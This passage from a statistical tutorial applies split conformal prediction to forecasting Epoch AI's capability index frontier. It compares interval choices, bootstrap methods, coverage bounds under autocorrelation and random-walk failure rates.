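The largest scaled error is GPT-5 Pro's, 2.33/1.32 = 1.76. Multiplying by 2.00 gives a margin of 3.52 and an interval from 158.52 to 165.57, about 50% wider than before. The scaling widened the interval because the largest error came first, close to the fitted data, where the formula predicts the smallest errors. Six errors are too few to tell whether that was luck or the formula is wrong for this series.

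The analyst has to know the scaling factor before seeing the outcome. It can therefore be based on the release date, which the forecast takes as given, but not on the width of Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for the new model, because that width only becomes available with the score.

### Refitting after each release

Most forecasters would refit the line after every release rather than leave it unchanged from August 2025 to June 2026. They would use six records to forecast the seventh, seven to forecast the eighth, and so on. The errors are −2.33, −0.02, +1.20, −0.02, +1.32 and +2.33. The slope drops to 12.7 points a year after GPT-5 Pro and rises back to 14.0 after GPT-5.5 Pro. The line through all twelve records forecasts 161.78 for Claude Fable 5, and with q equal to 2.33 the interval runs from 159.45 to 164.12.

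Refitting also seems to solve the problem of 90% coverage. If the analyst starts with three records, there are nine forecasts before Claude Fable 5, and the largest error is still 2.33. The interval from 159.45 to 164.12 could then be labeled a 90% interval, and its trend line would be fitted to twelve records.

However, no proof supports the label. The scores come from nine different lines, and GPT-5 Pro's value is the outcome in one score and part of the data used to fit the lines for the next five. The early lines are also fitted to fewer points, so their errors may be larger than those of the line used for the final forecast. That would make the interval too wide, which is the safer direction, but a change of trend could easily make it too narrow.

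| Choice | Forecast | Interval | Coverage if scores are exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 6, calibrate 6 | 162.05 | 159.71 to 164.38 | 86% |
| Fit 3, calibrate 9, 80% target | 162.58 | 161.11 to 164.06 | 80% |
| Fit 3, calibrate 9, 90% target | 162.58 | 160.01 to 165.16 | 90% |
| Fit 8, calibrate 4 | 160.10 | 156.86 to 163.34 | 80% |
| Fit 6, signed errors | 162.05 | 159.71 to 163.52 | 71% |
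| Fit 6, scaled errors | 162.05 | 158.52 to 165.57 | 86% |
| Refit after each release, 6 errors | 161.78 | 159.45 to 164.12 | 86%, but refitting breaks exchangeability |

All seven intervals contain 162.48, so this one outcome can't distinguish between them. The forecasts differ by up to 2.5 points, and the widths range from 2.9 to 7.1. An analyst who chose an interval after seeing the table could make the frontier look more or less predictable, so the split and the score need to be fixed in advance. The even split with absolute errors is a reasonable default here because it is less sensitive to a single early score than the other split tested above, and the calculation is simple enough to check by hand.

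### Epoch AI's interval, step by step

Epoch AI computes its 90% prediction interval from all thirteen records, without a calibration set. It assumes a shape for the error distribution and simulates the uncertainty in the ECI values.

The simulation is a bootstrap, which means redrawing the data at random with replacement and repeating the estimate. In its domain-specific indices, for example, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes redrawing each AI model's benchmark results and estimating its capability again. An AI model whose score depends on one unusually good result will get a lower value in the redraws that leave that result out. For the frontier trend, Epoch AI uses 500 bootstrap samples of the ECI and proceeds as follows:

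1. In each sample, fit a straight line to the frontier by least squares. Record its intercept, its slope, the standard deviation of the records around it, and the degrees of freedom, which are 11 for a line through thirteen points.
2. For a given release date, centre a Student-t distribution on the value of that line. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, to allow for having estimated the standard deviation from few points.
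3. Average the 500 distributions into one mixture.
4. Report the 5th and 95th percentiles of the mixture.

Averaging the distributions gives a wider range than averaging the endpoints of 500 separate intervals. Suppose there were only two samples, with lines that predict 160 and 164, and the records scattered around each line with a standard deviation of 1 point. The separate 90% intervals would be about 158.2 to 161.8 and 162.2 to 165.8, and averaging their endpoints would give 160.2 to 163.8. The 90% interval from the averaged distribution would be about 158.6 to 165.4, because it also includes the difference between the two predictions.

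For 9 June 2026, the central trend is at 161.95 and the interval runs from 158.91 to 166.90, which is 3.04 points below the trend to 4.95 above it. At the start of the series, on 12 September 2024, the interval extends further below the trend (3.96 points) than above it (3.32). Many of the 500 lines are therefore probably steeper than the central one, so they start lower and end higher.

The interval also widens with distance from the middle of the data. It is 6.1 points wide in June 2025, 8.0 a year later and 10.1 by 1 January 2027. The plain conformal interval stays 4.7 points wide throughout.

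### What the Student-t shape buys

Much of the difference between the two methods comes from the tails. Split conformal prediction cannot give a finite 90% interval from six scores. A Student-t distribution extends the pattern of the middle-sized errors into the tails, so it can give a 90%, 95% or 99% interval from the same six points.

A simpler version shows how much the interval depends on that assumption. The textbook 90% interval for a line through the first twelve records, with no bootstrap, is 159.28 to 164.28. This is about as wide as the conformal interval with 86% coverage. At 90%, the conformal method would give an infinite interval from the same data.

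The parametric interval assumes that the records scatter independently around a straight line, with constant spread and normally distributed errors. Thirteen points are too few to confirm this, especially in the tails. The conformal interval requires only exchangeable errors, but both intervals fail if the frontier bends away from the line.

Epoch AI's formula also leaves out part of the uncertainty in the fitted line. Within each bootstrap sample, it treats the line as exact and uses only the standard deviation of the records around it. The textbook formula would multiply that standard deviation by a factor like h above, which is 1.12 for thirteen records and a release on 9 June 2026. The line varies between bootstrap samples, but only because of uncertainty in the ECI scores. Because the records scatter around the trend, a line fitted to thirteen of them would be uncertain even if every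 score were measured perfectly.

### Measurement error

The bootstrap still nearly doubles the interval's width, from 4.2 points to 8.0 with the 500 samples. Without resampling, Epoch AI's formula applied to the published values gives a standard deviation of 1.16 points around the line and a 90% interval from 159.88 to 164.03.

Split conformal prediction accounts for measurement error without modelling it. Each calibration error is the gap between a forecast and a published ECI score, so it already includes the noise in that score. This works as long as the next score is about as noisy as the earlier ones, which may not be the case. Epoch AI's 90% uncertainty intervals widen from 3.6 points for GPT-5 Pro to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, so the calibration errors may come from a period when the index was more precise.

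Part of this widening comes from the scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that each uncertainty interval describes a position relative to the scale's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An AI model far above GPT-5 has a more uncertain position, but its neighbours share much of that uncertainty. Claude Fable 5's interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points, but the records scatter around their trend by only 1.16 points.

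A revision in summer 2026 is consistent with this. In June, ProPakistani reported ECI scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, both scores had risen by roughly one and a half points, to 162.48 and 161.71, and the gap between them had hardly changed.

Whether an interval should include this shared error depends on what it is meant to predict. If the target is a value in the 1 September table, an error that stretches the whole upper end of the scale affects both the fitted records and the outcome, and mostly cancels. The scatter of the published scores already contains the noise that doesn't cancel, and the bootstrap adds more of it, so Epoch AI's interval is probably too wide. If the target is how far the next AI model's true capability is above GPT-5's, the interval should include the shared error, and the conformal interval is too narrow.

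The interval is also too narrow if the analyst calibrates on one version of the table and checks the outcome in another. A revision of 1.5 points would use up most of a 2.33-point margin. In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares ECI with a Bayesian one, which gives each AI model a probability distribution of scores and reports the mean. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the average change at about 1 point for AI models stronger than GPT-4. Anyone repeating the example on the current index will therefore get slightly different errors.

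### Comparing the two intervals

Both intervals contain Claude Fable 5's score of 162.48, but Epoch AI had already used that score to fit its trend. The conformal interval was a forecast of the score, because its line used data only up to August 2025 and its margin used errors only up to April 2026. Including the score gave Epoch AI only a small advantage here. Removing it from the fit lowers the central trend on 9 June from 161.95 to 161.78 and raises the standard deviation around it from 1.16 to 1.20. Only later releases can test both intervals as forecasts.

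For those releases, Claude Fable 5 becomes a seventh calibration record, with an error of 0.43. The 80% rank is now ⌈0.8 × 8⌉ = 7, which is still the largest error, so q stays at 2.33. Coverage is 7/8, or 88%. If the next record had come out on 1 October 2026, the conformal interval would have been 164.10 to 168.77. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that date is 162.99 to 172.12. The central forecasts are nearly identical, at 166.43 and 166.38, and most of the extra width in Epoch AI's interval is on the upper side.

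## How much coverage autocorrelation can cost

The coverage levels for the ECI intervals, such as 86% for the even split, assume exchangeable errors. Forecast errors from a time series usually keep some autocorrelation, so the intervals' actual coverage can be lower. The possible loss depends on how long the dependence lasts and how many calibration errors there are.

A case with three errors can be solved exactly. Suppose each error is the sum of a new normally distributed shock and the previous shock. Neighbouring errors then have a correlation of 0.5, while the first and third are independent. The analyst calibrates on the first two errors and uses the larger as an upper limit for the third. If the errors were exchangeable, each would be the largest one time in three, and the limit would hold with probability 66.7%. But the middle error is the largest a quarter of the time, because when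 it is high, its neighbours tend to be high too. The first and third are each the largest with probability 3/8. The error being predicted comes last, so the limit fails 37.5% of the time and coverage drops to 62.5%.

Autocorrelation therefore reduces coverage by about four percentage points here. For longer series, the loss can rarely be calculated exactly, and it depends on the error distribution, which the analyst doesn't know. The theory instead gives upper bounds on the loss that hold for every error distribution.

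### Two measures of dependence

The β-mixing coefficient compares the actual series with one whose later part has been made independent of its earlier part. For a series Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ and an independent copy Z′ of the whole series,

β(τ) = max over k of d_TV( (Z₁, …, Zₖ, Zₖ₊τ₊₁, …, Zₙ₊₁), (Z₁, …, Zₖ, Z′ₖ₊τ₊₁, …, Z′ₙ₊₁) ),

where d_TV is total variation distance. The formula deletes τ observations after position k, so the closest remaining observations on either side of the gap are τ + 1 steps apart. Some papers label the coefficient by the number of steps instead, which shifts the index by one.

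Barber and Pananjady introduced the switch coefficient because β(τ) measures departure from independence, while conformal prediction needs only exchangeability. Their coefficient measures how much the distribution changes when an old score takes the place of the newest one. Take eight scores in time order and a gap of τ = 2. Deleting scores 5 and 6 leaves

1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8.

Deleting scores 3 and 4 instead, and moving the first two scores to the end, gives

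5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2.

Each list has a run of four consecutive scores followed by a run of two. The first list ends with the newest score, score 8, and the second ends with score 2. If the scores are exchangeable, the two lists have the same distribution. The switch coefficient Ψ(k, τ) is the total variation distance between their distributions, where k is the position of the score that ends the second list (here k = 2).

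In general, with m = n + 1 scores, the lists are

(S₁, …, Sₘ₋τ₋ₖ, Sₘ₋ₖ₊₁, …, Sₘ) and (Sₖ₊τ₊₁, …, Sₘ, S₁, …, Sₖ).

If k is too large to leave room for the gap, the definition uses two runs of m − τ consecutive scores, one ending at Sₘ and the other at Sₖ. The coverage bound uses Ψ̄(τ), the average of Ψ(k, τ) over all m positions.

The coin series, in which neighbouring values share a toss, shows why the gap is useful. If no value is deleted, the rearranged list puts the last value next to the first. These two values share no toss, so a 2 can sit next to a 0, which never happens in the real series. When one value is deleted, both lists contain a place where adjacent values share no toss, so their distributions match and the switch coefficient is zero.

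For any stationary series, Ψ(k, τ) is at most 2β(τ). Each list consists of two pieces separated by τ observations in the original series. Making the pieces independent changes each list's distribution by at most β(τ), and the two lists then have the same distribution.

The switch coefficient can also be much smaller than 2β(τ). In the exchangeable series determined by a single toss, β(τ) is one half for every gap, but all the switch coefficients are zero. For the series 1, 2, 3 and so on, nearly all the switch coefficients equal 1, the largest possible value, so the bounds below give no coverage guarantee.

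### The square-root bound

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, showed that split conformal prediction keeps approximately its nominal coverage on stationary β-mixing data, without any change to the procedure. Their proof divides the calibration set into blocks, treats alternate blocks as independent at a cost measured by β, and applies Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. For a forecaster trained on separate data, Barber and Pananjady summarise the resulting bound on the loss as

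min over τ of √(τ/n) + 2β(τ),

leaving out logarithmic factors. A longer gap weakens the remaining dependence but increases the first term, and the minimum is the best compromise. If the forecaster was trained on earlier data from the same series, the bound has two more terms of the same form for the dependence between training and calibration data.

The bound shows that the loss disappears as the calibration set grows, but it is far too loose for short series. With 100 independent calibration errors and a 90% target, the full formula allows a loss of about 28 percentage points. The true loss is less than one point, and it arises only because Oliveira and colleagues leave out the "+ 1" in the rank.

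The square root comes from the method of proof, which requires the errors in a single calibration set to represent the error distribution well. Coverage from a single set does vary by an amount of order 1/√n, as in the Beta calculation. But the guarantee concerns coverage averaged over calibration sets, and sets that give too much coverage offset those that give too little.

*Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) gives a similar square-root bound for series in which the next value depends on the past only through the present. It also considers thinning, or calibrating on every K-th observation to reduce dependence. Thinning does not improve the square-root bound, because the loss of data cancels the gain from weaker dependence. But a separate analysis in the paper shows that suitable thinning reduces the coverage loss to about t/(n ln n), where t is the mixing time, roughly the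 number of steps before the starting point stops affecting the series. Thinning can still leave too little data in a short series. If only neighbouring errors are dependent, keeping every other one of twelve leaves six independent errors, which are too few for a finite 90% interval.

### A bound proportional to τ/n

Barber and Pananjady replaced the square root with a term proportional to τ/n. Suppose the forecaster was trained on separate data and uses the last L observations to make each forecast. With n observations for calibration, there are n − L scores, because the first L observations have too little history before them. If the series is stationary, the coverage is at least

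1 − α − min over τ of [ (τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ) ].

A forecaster is memoryless if L = 0. It may use the release date or other information about the new observation, but not recent outcomes. If the data are also independent, setting τ = 0 makes both terms zero, and the bound reduces to the ordinary conformal guarantee.

The more general version of the theorem uses the switch coefficients of the scores and does not require stationarity. For a memoryless forecaster, the coverage loss is at most the minimum over τ of τ/(n + 1) + Ψ̄(τ).

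The proof is mostly counting. Assume there are no ties, and let j be the number of ranks that count as a miss. The interval then misses when the new score is among the j largest of all m = n + 1 scores. With 12 calibration scores and an 80% target, q is the 11th smallest of them, so j = 2.

1. Delete τ of the calibration scores. If the new score is not among the j largest of the remaining scores, it can't be among the j largest of the full list, because putting scores back never improves its position from the top. The coverage is therefore at least the probability that the new score avoids the top j places in the shortened list.
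2. Replace the shortened list with the rearranged one, which ends in the old score Sₖ. By the definition of total variation distance, the probability that the last score avoids the top j places changes by at most Ψ(k, τ).
3. Return to the full list. If Sₖ is not among its j + τ largest scores, deleting τ others can't lift it into the top j.
4. Average over all positions k. Exactly m − j − τ of the m scores lie outside the top j + τ, whatever the series looks like.

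Coverage is therefore at least (m − j − τ)/m − Ψ̄(τ). In the example with 12 calibration scores, if dependence ends after one step, setting τ = 1 makes the switch coefficients zero, so coverage is at least 10/13, or 77%. Rounding had raised the nominal 80% to 11/13, or 85%, so dependence lowers the guarantee by 1/13.

This argument relies only on the fact that deleting a few calibration scores can't move a rank very far, which Barber and Pananjady describe as the stability of the quantile. The scores don't have to represent the error distribution well.

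Memory raises the bound on coverage loss because neighbouring scores then share inputs. A forecast that repeats the previous value has memory L = 1. With 12 observations and dependence that ends after one step, this raises the bound from 1/13 (7.7 percentage points) to 2/12 (16.7 points). Even for independent data, the bound with L = 1 is 1/12.

### When the forecaster is trained on the same series

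An analyst with one short series has to train the forecaster on the earlier part and calibrate on the rest, so the first calibration observation comes right after the training data. If the training period ended with unusually high values, the forecaster has partly adapted to them, and the next observation is probably high as well. Its error will tend to be smaller than the errors for later observations. The first few calibration scores can therefore have a different distribution from the later ones, even when the series is stationary.

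Barber and Pananjady deal with this by leaving the first τ* calibration scores out of the analysis. The analyst still uses them to compute q. With n₁ calibration observations, the loss is at most

min over τ and τ* of [ (τ + ατ* + L)/(n₁ − τ* − L + 1) + 2β(τ) + 2β(τ*) ].

The number of scores left out is multiplied by α because leaving them out changes the argument only slightly. A miss still means that the new score is among the j largest, but the list is a little shorter, so the share of ranks that count as misses rises a little above α. At 90% coverage, leaving out one score adds about a tenth as much to the possible loss of coverage as deleting one for the switch.

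If dependence ends after one step and the forecaster is memoryless, setting τ = τ* = 1 gives a coverage loss of at most (1 + α)/n₁, or 1.1/n₁ for a 90% interval. With 12 calibration errors, this bound is 9.2 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for a forecaster trained on separate data.

### Bounds for short series

The bound is easiest to calculate when dependence ends after one step, as in the coin series. For a memoryless forecaster trained on separate data, it is then 1/(n + 1), which is 14.3 percentage points for n = 6, 7.7 for n = 12, and 1 for n = 99.

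Dependence that fades gradually is more realistic. In a first-order autoregressive series, or AR(1), each error is φ times the previous one plus new noise. If the noise is normally distributed, errors h steps apart have a correlation of φʰ. The latest value contains all the past's information about the future, so β(τ) depends only on the last error before the gap and the first one after it. Their correlation is ρ = φ^(τ+1).

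The Kullback–Leibler divergence between this pair's joint distribution and the distribution it would have under independence is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). Pinsker's inequality states that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. Therefore

2β(τ) ≤ √(−ln(1 − ρ²)),

which is close to ρ when ρ is small. For φ = 0.5 and n = 12, the best gap is τ = 2. The correlation across it is 0.125, and the bound is 2/13 + 0.125, or about 28 percentage points. For n = 100 the best gap is τ = 5, and the bound is 5/101 + 0.016, or 6.5 points.

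The table gives the largest possible loss of coverage, in percentage points, for a memoryless forecaster. "Separate" means the forecaster was trained on other data, and "split" means it was trained on the earlier part of the same series, with a 90% target.

| Calibration errors | One-step dependence, separate | One-step dependence, split | AR(1) with φ = 0.5, separate | AR(1) with φ = 0.5, split |
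|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 28 | 42 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 16 | 21 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In the AR(1) columns, ten times as much data reduces the bound by less than a factor of ten because the best gap grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

Reducing the AR(1) bound to 5 points takes about 140 calibration errors, even with a forecaster trained on separate data. Reasoning records in the ECI arrive every 53 days on average, so collecting that many would take about twenty years. Sampling the frontier more often doesn't solve the problem. If the dependence lasts three months, daily sampling produces many more errors than monthly sampling, but the gap τ has to grow in the same proportion, so τ/n stays about the same.

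With the six calibration errors from an even split of the ECI, coverage under exchangeability would be 86% (α = 1/7), and the loss is measured from that figure rather than from the nominal 80%. If dependence ended after one record, coverage would be at least 67%. With AR(1) errors and a correlation of 0.5, the guaranteed minimum would be only 22%, too low to help a planner. Both figures ignore the error in the fitted slope, which makes forecast errors grow over time and so violates the stationarity assumption.

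### Worst cases and typical losses

The guaranteed minimum of 22% has to hold for every stationary series with the same mixing coefficients, including very strange ones, so it is not an estimate of the interval's likely coverage. Barber and Pananjady constructed one such strange series to find out how much their result could be improved.

In their construction, one hidden random draw determines how the whole series behaves. With probability b/4, the scores climb by one at every step, starting from a random point on a very long cycle. Otherwise, the scores are independent draws. The random starting point makes the series stationary, although a climbing stretch looks like a steady trend. During a climb, the new score is almost always the largest so far, so the interval misses it. Overall coverage is therefore about (1 − b/4)(1 − α), while the bound on the coverage loss is at most b.

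For b = 0.2 and a 90% target, the series climbs 5% of the time. Coverage is 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, a loss of 4.5 percentage points, while the bound on the loss is 20 points. The loss is always (1 − α)/4 times the bound, or 0.225 times here, so a proof that used only stationarity and the mixing coefficients could improve the bound by at most a factor of about 4.4 at 90% coverage.

The bad series combines ordinary noise with a small chance of a persistent trend in the errors. This is a realistic worry for AI forecasts, because a change in the pace of progress would produce such a trend. An analyst with only a few calibration errors, all from before the change, could not anticipate it.

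Mild, short-lived autocorrelation usually lowers coverage by much less than the bound allows. In the example with three errors, the loss was 4.2 percentage points, while the bound for n = 2 is 33 points. In Barber and Pananjady's moving-average simulation, which covers longer series, each error was the sum of the latest t + 1 standard normal shocks, so neighbouring errors have a correlation of t/(t + 1), and errors more than t steps apart are independent.

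For this design β(t) = 0, and setting τ = t gives a loss of at most t/(n + 1). The measured losses also appeared proportional to t/n. The older square-root bound could not explain this pattern, since under it quadrupling the data only halves the loss.

In another moving-average simulation, *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) found that split conformal stayed close to 90% coverage with 200 observations, half of them used for calibration. The ordinary jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time instead of splitting the data, sometimes fell far short of 90%.

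Autocorrelation can also make an interval too wide. If the scores have no ties, the coverage of a memoryless forecaster exceeds ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1) by at most the same amount, τ/(n + 1) + Ψ̄(τ). With 12 calibration errors, an 80% target and dependence that ends after one step, the coverage lies between 10/13 (77%) and 12/13 (92%).

### The dependence of the scores

The autocorrelation that matters is that of the conformity scores. Successive reasoning records in the ECI have a correlation of 0.98, but most of it comes from the upward trend, which a good forecaster removes from the errors. Putting 0.98 into the AR(1) formula would therefore wrongly suggest that conformal prediction is hopeless for this series.

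Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, give an extreme example. The outcome is a long-memory series plus independent noise, where long memory means that the autocorrelations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. The forecaster observes the long-memory series and uses it as the forecast. The errors are then just the independent noise, so the ordinary conformal guarantee holds exactly, however persistent the outcomes are.

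Taking absolute values also removes some of the dependence. For normally distributed errors with correlation ρ, the squared errors have a correlation of only ρ², because a positive error can be followed by a negative one of similar size. The same Gaussian AR(1) series can therefore be given a better bound by working with the absolute errors. Like the signed errors, they depend on the past only through the latest value. Expanding their joint density in powers of ρ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

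2β(τ) ≤ ρ²/√(1 − ρ⁴),

where β(τ) now describes the absolute errors. For φ = 0.5 and a forecaster trained on separate data, the bound drops from 28 to 14 percentage points at n = 12, and from 6.5 to 3.4 at n = 100. Neither the series nor the interval has changed. The earlier bounds counted dependence between the signs of the errors, which has no effect on a symmetric interval.

The simulations by Oliveira and colleagues also show that dependence in the raw series may matter little. They used machine-learning models to forecast AR(1) series from the previous 11 values, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage stayed above 89% for autoregressive coefficients up to 0.99. An earlier version of the paper, *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022), reports that coverage fell to 81% at a coefficient of 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999.

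A series with a coefficient of 0.99 is very persistent, but a forecaster that uses the previous value can remove most of that persistence, leaving errors close to independent noise. At 0.999 and above, the series probably moved outside the range of the training data, where the forecaster had learned nothing useful. These results therefore show that a good forecaster can turn a very persistent series into nearly exchangeable errors, not that split conformal tolerates errors with an autocorrelation of 0.99.

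The earlier version also tested the method on one-minute data for the euro–dollar exchange rate, Brent crude oil and the S&P 500 index. The forecasters predicted returns, the percentage changes from one minute to the next, rather than prices. With 500 calibration points in a moving window, coverage over 2021 was slightly below 90% for all three. These calibration sets are about forty times as large as any available from the ECI frontier, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works with six or twelve errors.

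### What stationarity and mixing leave out

Every bound in terms of β(τ) assumes stationarity. Without it, a small β(τ) does not guarantee good coverage. For example, independent errors whose average size doubles every year have β(τ) = 0 for every gap, but an interval calibrated on last year's errors will be too narrow this year. The switch coefficients reflect this kind of change, because a list ending with a recent, large error has a different distribution from one ending with an old, small error.

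Oliveira and colleagues extend their result to non-stationary data by adding a penalty for drift, equal to the total variation distance between the distribution of the new observation and that of a randomly chosen calibration observation. This penalty is also a worst case. Suppose the calibration errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mean of the new error has shifted to 0.5. The distance between the two distributions is 0.20, so the penalty is 20 percentage points, but the coverage of an interval of ±1.64 falls only from 90% to 86%.

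A stationary series can also fail to mix even though its autocorrelation fades quickly. Zhai and colleagues describe one in which each value is half the sum of the previous value and a coin toss, counted as 0 or 1. In binary, the digits after the point record the tosses, latest first, so a value far in the future still contains the whole past and β(τ) never falls towards zero. But the effect of any one toss on the value halves at every step, so old tosses soon have almost no influence on the size of the errors.

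Their bounds measure that shrinking influence instead of β(τ). For series where it fades fast enough, they prove that the coverage error shrinks at least as fast as n to the power −1/3, or −1/2 if the errors also meet a smoothness condition. In a simulation of a similar series that doesn't mix, the 90% interval had 88.8% coverage with 32 calibration errors and 90.2% with 4,096. The result covers more kinds of series than Barber and Pananjady's result for series that mix quickly, but the proven rates are slower, so it gives no sharper guarantee for a short series. It also still requires stationarity, and AI capability errors may not be stationary if the trend changes or the forecast line has the wrong slope.

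## Checking the forecast errors for drift, breaks and random-walk behaviour

The coverage bounds based on mixing assume that the forecast errors are stationary, so an analyst should check for this. The usual checks are to plot the errors against time, estimate their autocorrelation, test for random-walk behaviour and for a break in the trend, and try other trend shapes. With thirteen records, these checks have little power. They can reveal a serious problem, but passing them is weak evidence that the interval is sound.

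### Plotting the errors against time

The line fitted to the first six reasoning records missed the next seven by −2.33, −1.18, −0.05, −1.06, +0.20, +1.47 and +0.43 points, in order of release. The errors rise almost steadily, with the later error higher in 19 of the 21 possible pairs.

If the errors were exchangeable, all 5,040 orders of seven numbers would be equally likely. Only 27 of them have two or fewer pairs out of sequence. Counting equally steady declines, the probability of a pattern this strong is 54/5,040, or about 1.1%. This test is exact for any error distribution, and the signed errors fail it.

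The absolute errors pass this check, because the later error is larger in only 8 of the 21 pairs, when chance would give 10 or 11. But taking absolute values hides the drift in the signed errors. If that drift continued, the absolute errors would grow too.

A wrongly estimated slope can produce such a drift even if the pace of progress never changed. The seven errors rise by about 4.3 points a year, with a standard error of about 2.5 if the records scatter independently around a straight trend with a standard deviation of 1.16 points. That standard error includes the uncertainty in the slope estimated from six records. So the evidence that progress sped up after August 2025 is fairly weak. The evidence that the errors are not exchangeable is stronger, and the guarantee depends on exchangeability whatever causes the drift.

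A later release suggests that the drift did not continue. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model an ECI of 166. The six-record line reached 166 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use. A line with the extra 4.3 points a year would have been at about 168 by then. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI had since refitted the index, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score had moved from 161.06 to 162.

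### What a low autocorrelation leaves open

A line fitted to all thirteen records leaves residuals with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.03. The usual standard error is 1/√13, or 0.28, so a rough 95% interval for the true value runs from −0.52 to 0.57.

Even that interval understates how dependent the errors could be, because the fitted line absorbs some of any slow movement in them and so lowers the estimate. For independent, normally distributed errors on these thirteen dates, the average estimate is −0.15. If neighbouring errors had a true correlation of 0.5, fading as in the AR(1) series, the average estimate would be about 0.20. The observed 0.03 is almost exactly halfway between these averages.

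With six calibration errors, coverage is 86% if the errors are independent, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 22% if they have an AR(1) correlation of 0.5.

A one-sided 5% test that allows for the bias would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about four times in ten. The cruder rule of flagging anything above 0.54 would detect it about one time in ten. Around thirty records are needed for 80% power. At one record every 53 days, the ECI would take another two and a half years to reach that number.

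Zero autocorrelation would not establish independence either. Suppose errors are large for a year and then small for a year, with a fair coin deciding each sign. The signed errors have no autocorrelation, but an interval calibrated in the year of small errors will fail often in the year of large ones, so the analyst should also check the absolute errors for autocorrelation. The absolute ECI residuals have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.42, about one and a half standard errors below zero, so large and small misses have tended to alternate.

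### A random walk forecast from a fixed starting point

In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random step, so the effect of each step is permanent. AI progress could behave like this. If a new training method raises capability by three points more than expected, later models will probably keep those three points. If the extra three points are measurement noise, the next record should fall back towards the trend line.

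Suppose the series rises by a known amount each period, plus a step ξ. The steps are independent, symmetric around zero and continuous, so ties have probability zero. An analyst forecasts every later value from the same starting point. After t periods the error is

Sₜ = ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₜ.

The first n₁ errors form the calibration set, and the largest signed error among them is the upper limit for the next error. If the errors were exchangeable, the next one would exceed this limit with probability 1/(n₁ + 1).

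The new error exceeds all n calibration errors with actual probability g(n). This happens exactly when the latest step is positive, the sum of the latest two steps is positive, and so on up to the sum of the latest n steps. So g(n) is the probability that a random walk stays above its starting point for n steps.

The formula for g(n) follows from asking where a walk reaches its highest point. Take a walk with n steps and n + 1 positions, counting the start. It peaks at position k if two things happen:

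1. The k positions before the peak are all lower. Looking backwards from the new value gave exactly this condition, so the probability is g(k).
2. The n − k positions after the peak are all lower. By symmetry, staying below for n − k steps is as likely as staying above, so the probability is g(n − k).

These conditions involve different steps and are therefore independent. The walk peaks somewhere, so the probabilities add up to 1:

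g(0)g(n) + g(1)g(n − 1) + … + g(n)g(0) = 1.

Since g(0) = 1, the case n = 1 gives 2g(1) = 1, so g(1) = 1/2. The case n = 2 gives 2g(2) + 1/4 = 1, so g(2) = 3/8. For the general solution, let G(s) be the sum of g(n)sⁿ over all n. The equation then says that G(s)² = 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s). Expanding G(s) = 1/√(1 − s) gives

g(n) = C(2n, n)/4ⁿ,

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. The mathematician Erik Sparre Andersen proved this result, and *A View From The Bridge Spanning Combinatorics and Probability* (2021) gives the matching law for the position of the peak.

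| Calibration errors (n₁) | Failure rate if exchangeable | Failure rate for the random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.3% | 22.6% |
| 9 | 10% | 18.5% |
| 19 | 5% | 12.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 5.7% |

More calibration data lower the failure rate, but the ratio of the actual rate to the nominal rate grows. *On the first positive position of a random walker* (2025) shows that the actual rate, g(n), approaches 1/√(πn). The nominal rate shrinks faster, like 1/n. With 99 errors, the limit fails nearly six times as often as the nominal rate implies.

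The reason is that a random walk tends to peak near one end, and the error being predicted always comes last. With ten errors, the first and last are each the largest 18.5% of the time, compared with only 6.7% for each of the two middle ones.

The result holds for any step distribution that meets the conditions, including distributions with extremely heavy tails. *An application of Sparre Andersen's fluctuation theorem* (2023) extends it to steps that are exchangeable and whose signs can be flipped without changing their joint distribution. For example, one random factor could make the steps all large or all small.

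Asymmetric steps change the failure rate. *Universal First-passage Properties of Discrete-time Random Walks and Levy Flights* (2009) describes a generalised theorem in which the rate depends on the probability that the sum of the first n steps is positive, for each n. If that probability were 60% for every n, a limit based on nine errors would fail 27.5% of the time. Underestimating the drift makes positive errors more likely and so raises the failure rate.

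The failure rate of a symmetric interval based on the largest absolute error has no universal formula. For long walks whose steps have finite variance, it is about π/2 times the one-sided rate, because the largest distance from the start grows that much faster than the highest point. With 99 errors, the symmetric interval fails around 9% of the time.

In the running example, the one-sided upper limit of 163.52 for Claude Fable 5 has 86% coverage if the forecast errors are exchangeable. If the frontier is a random walk with a known drift and evenly spaced records, coverage drops to 77%. An error in the starting level doesn't change coverage, because it adds the same amount to all seven forecast errors. Coverage is affected by an error in the slope and by the uneven gaps between records, since a step over 104 days probably varies more than a step over 16.

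### Forecasting from the latest record

Forecasting each value from the one before fixes the random-walk failure, because each error is then a single step ξ. The steps are exchangeable, so the limit fails at exactly the nominal rate.

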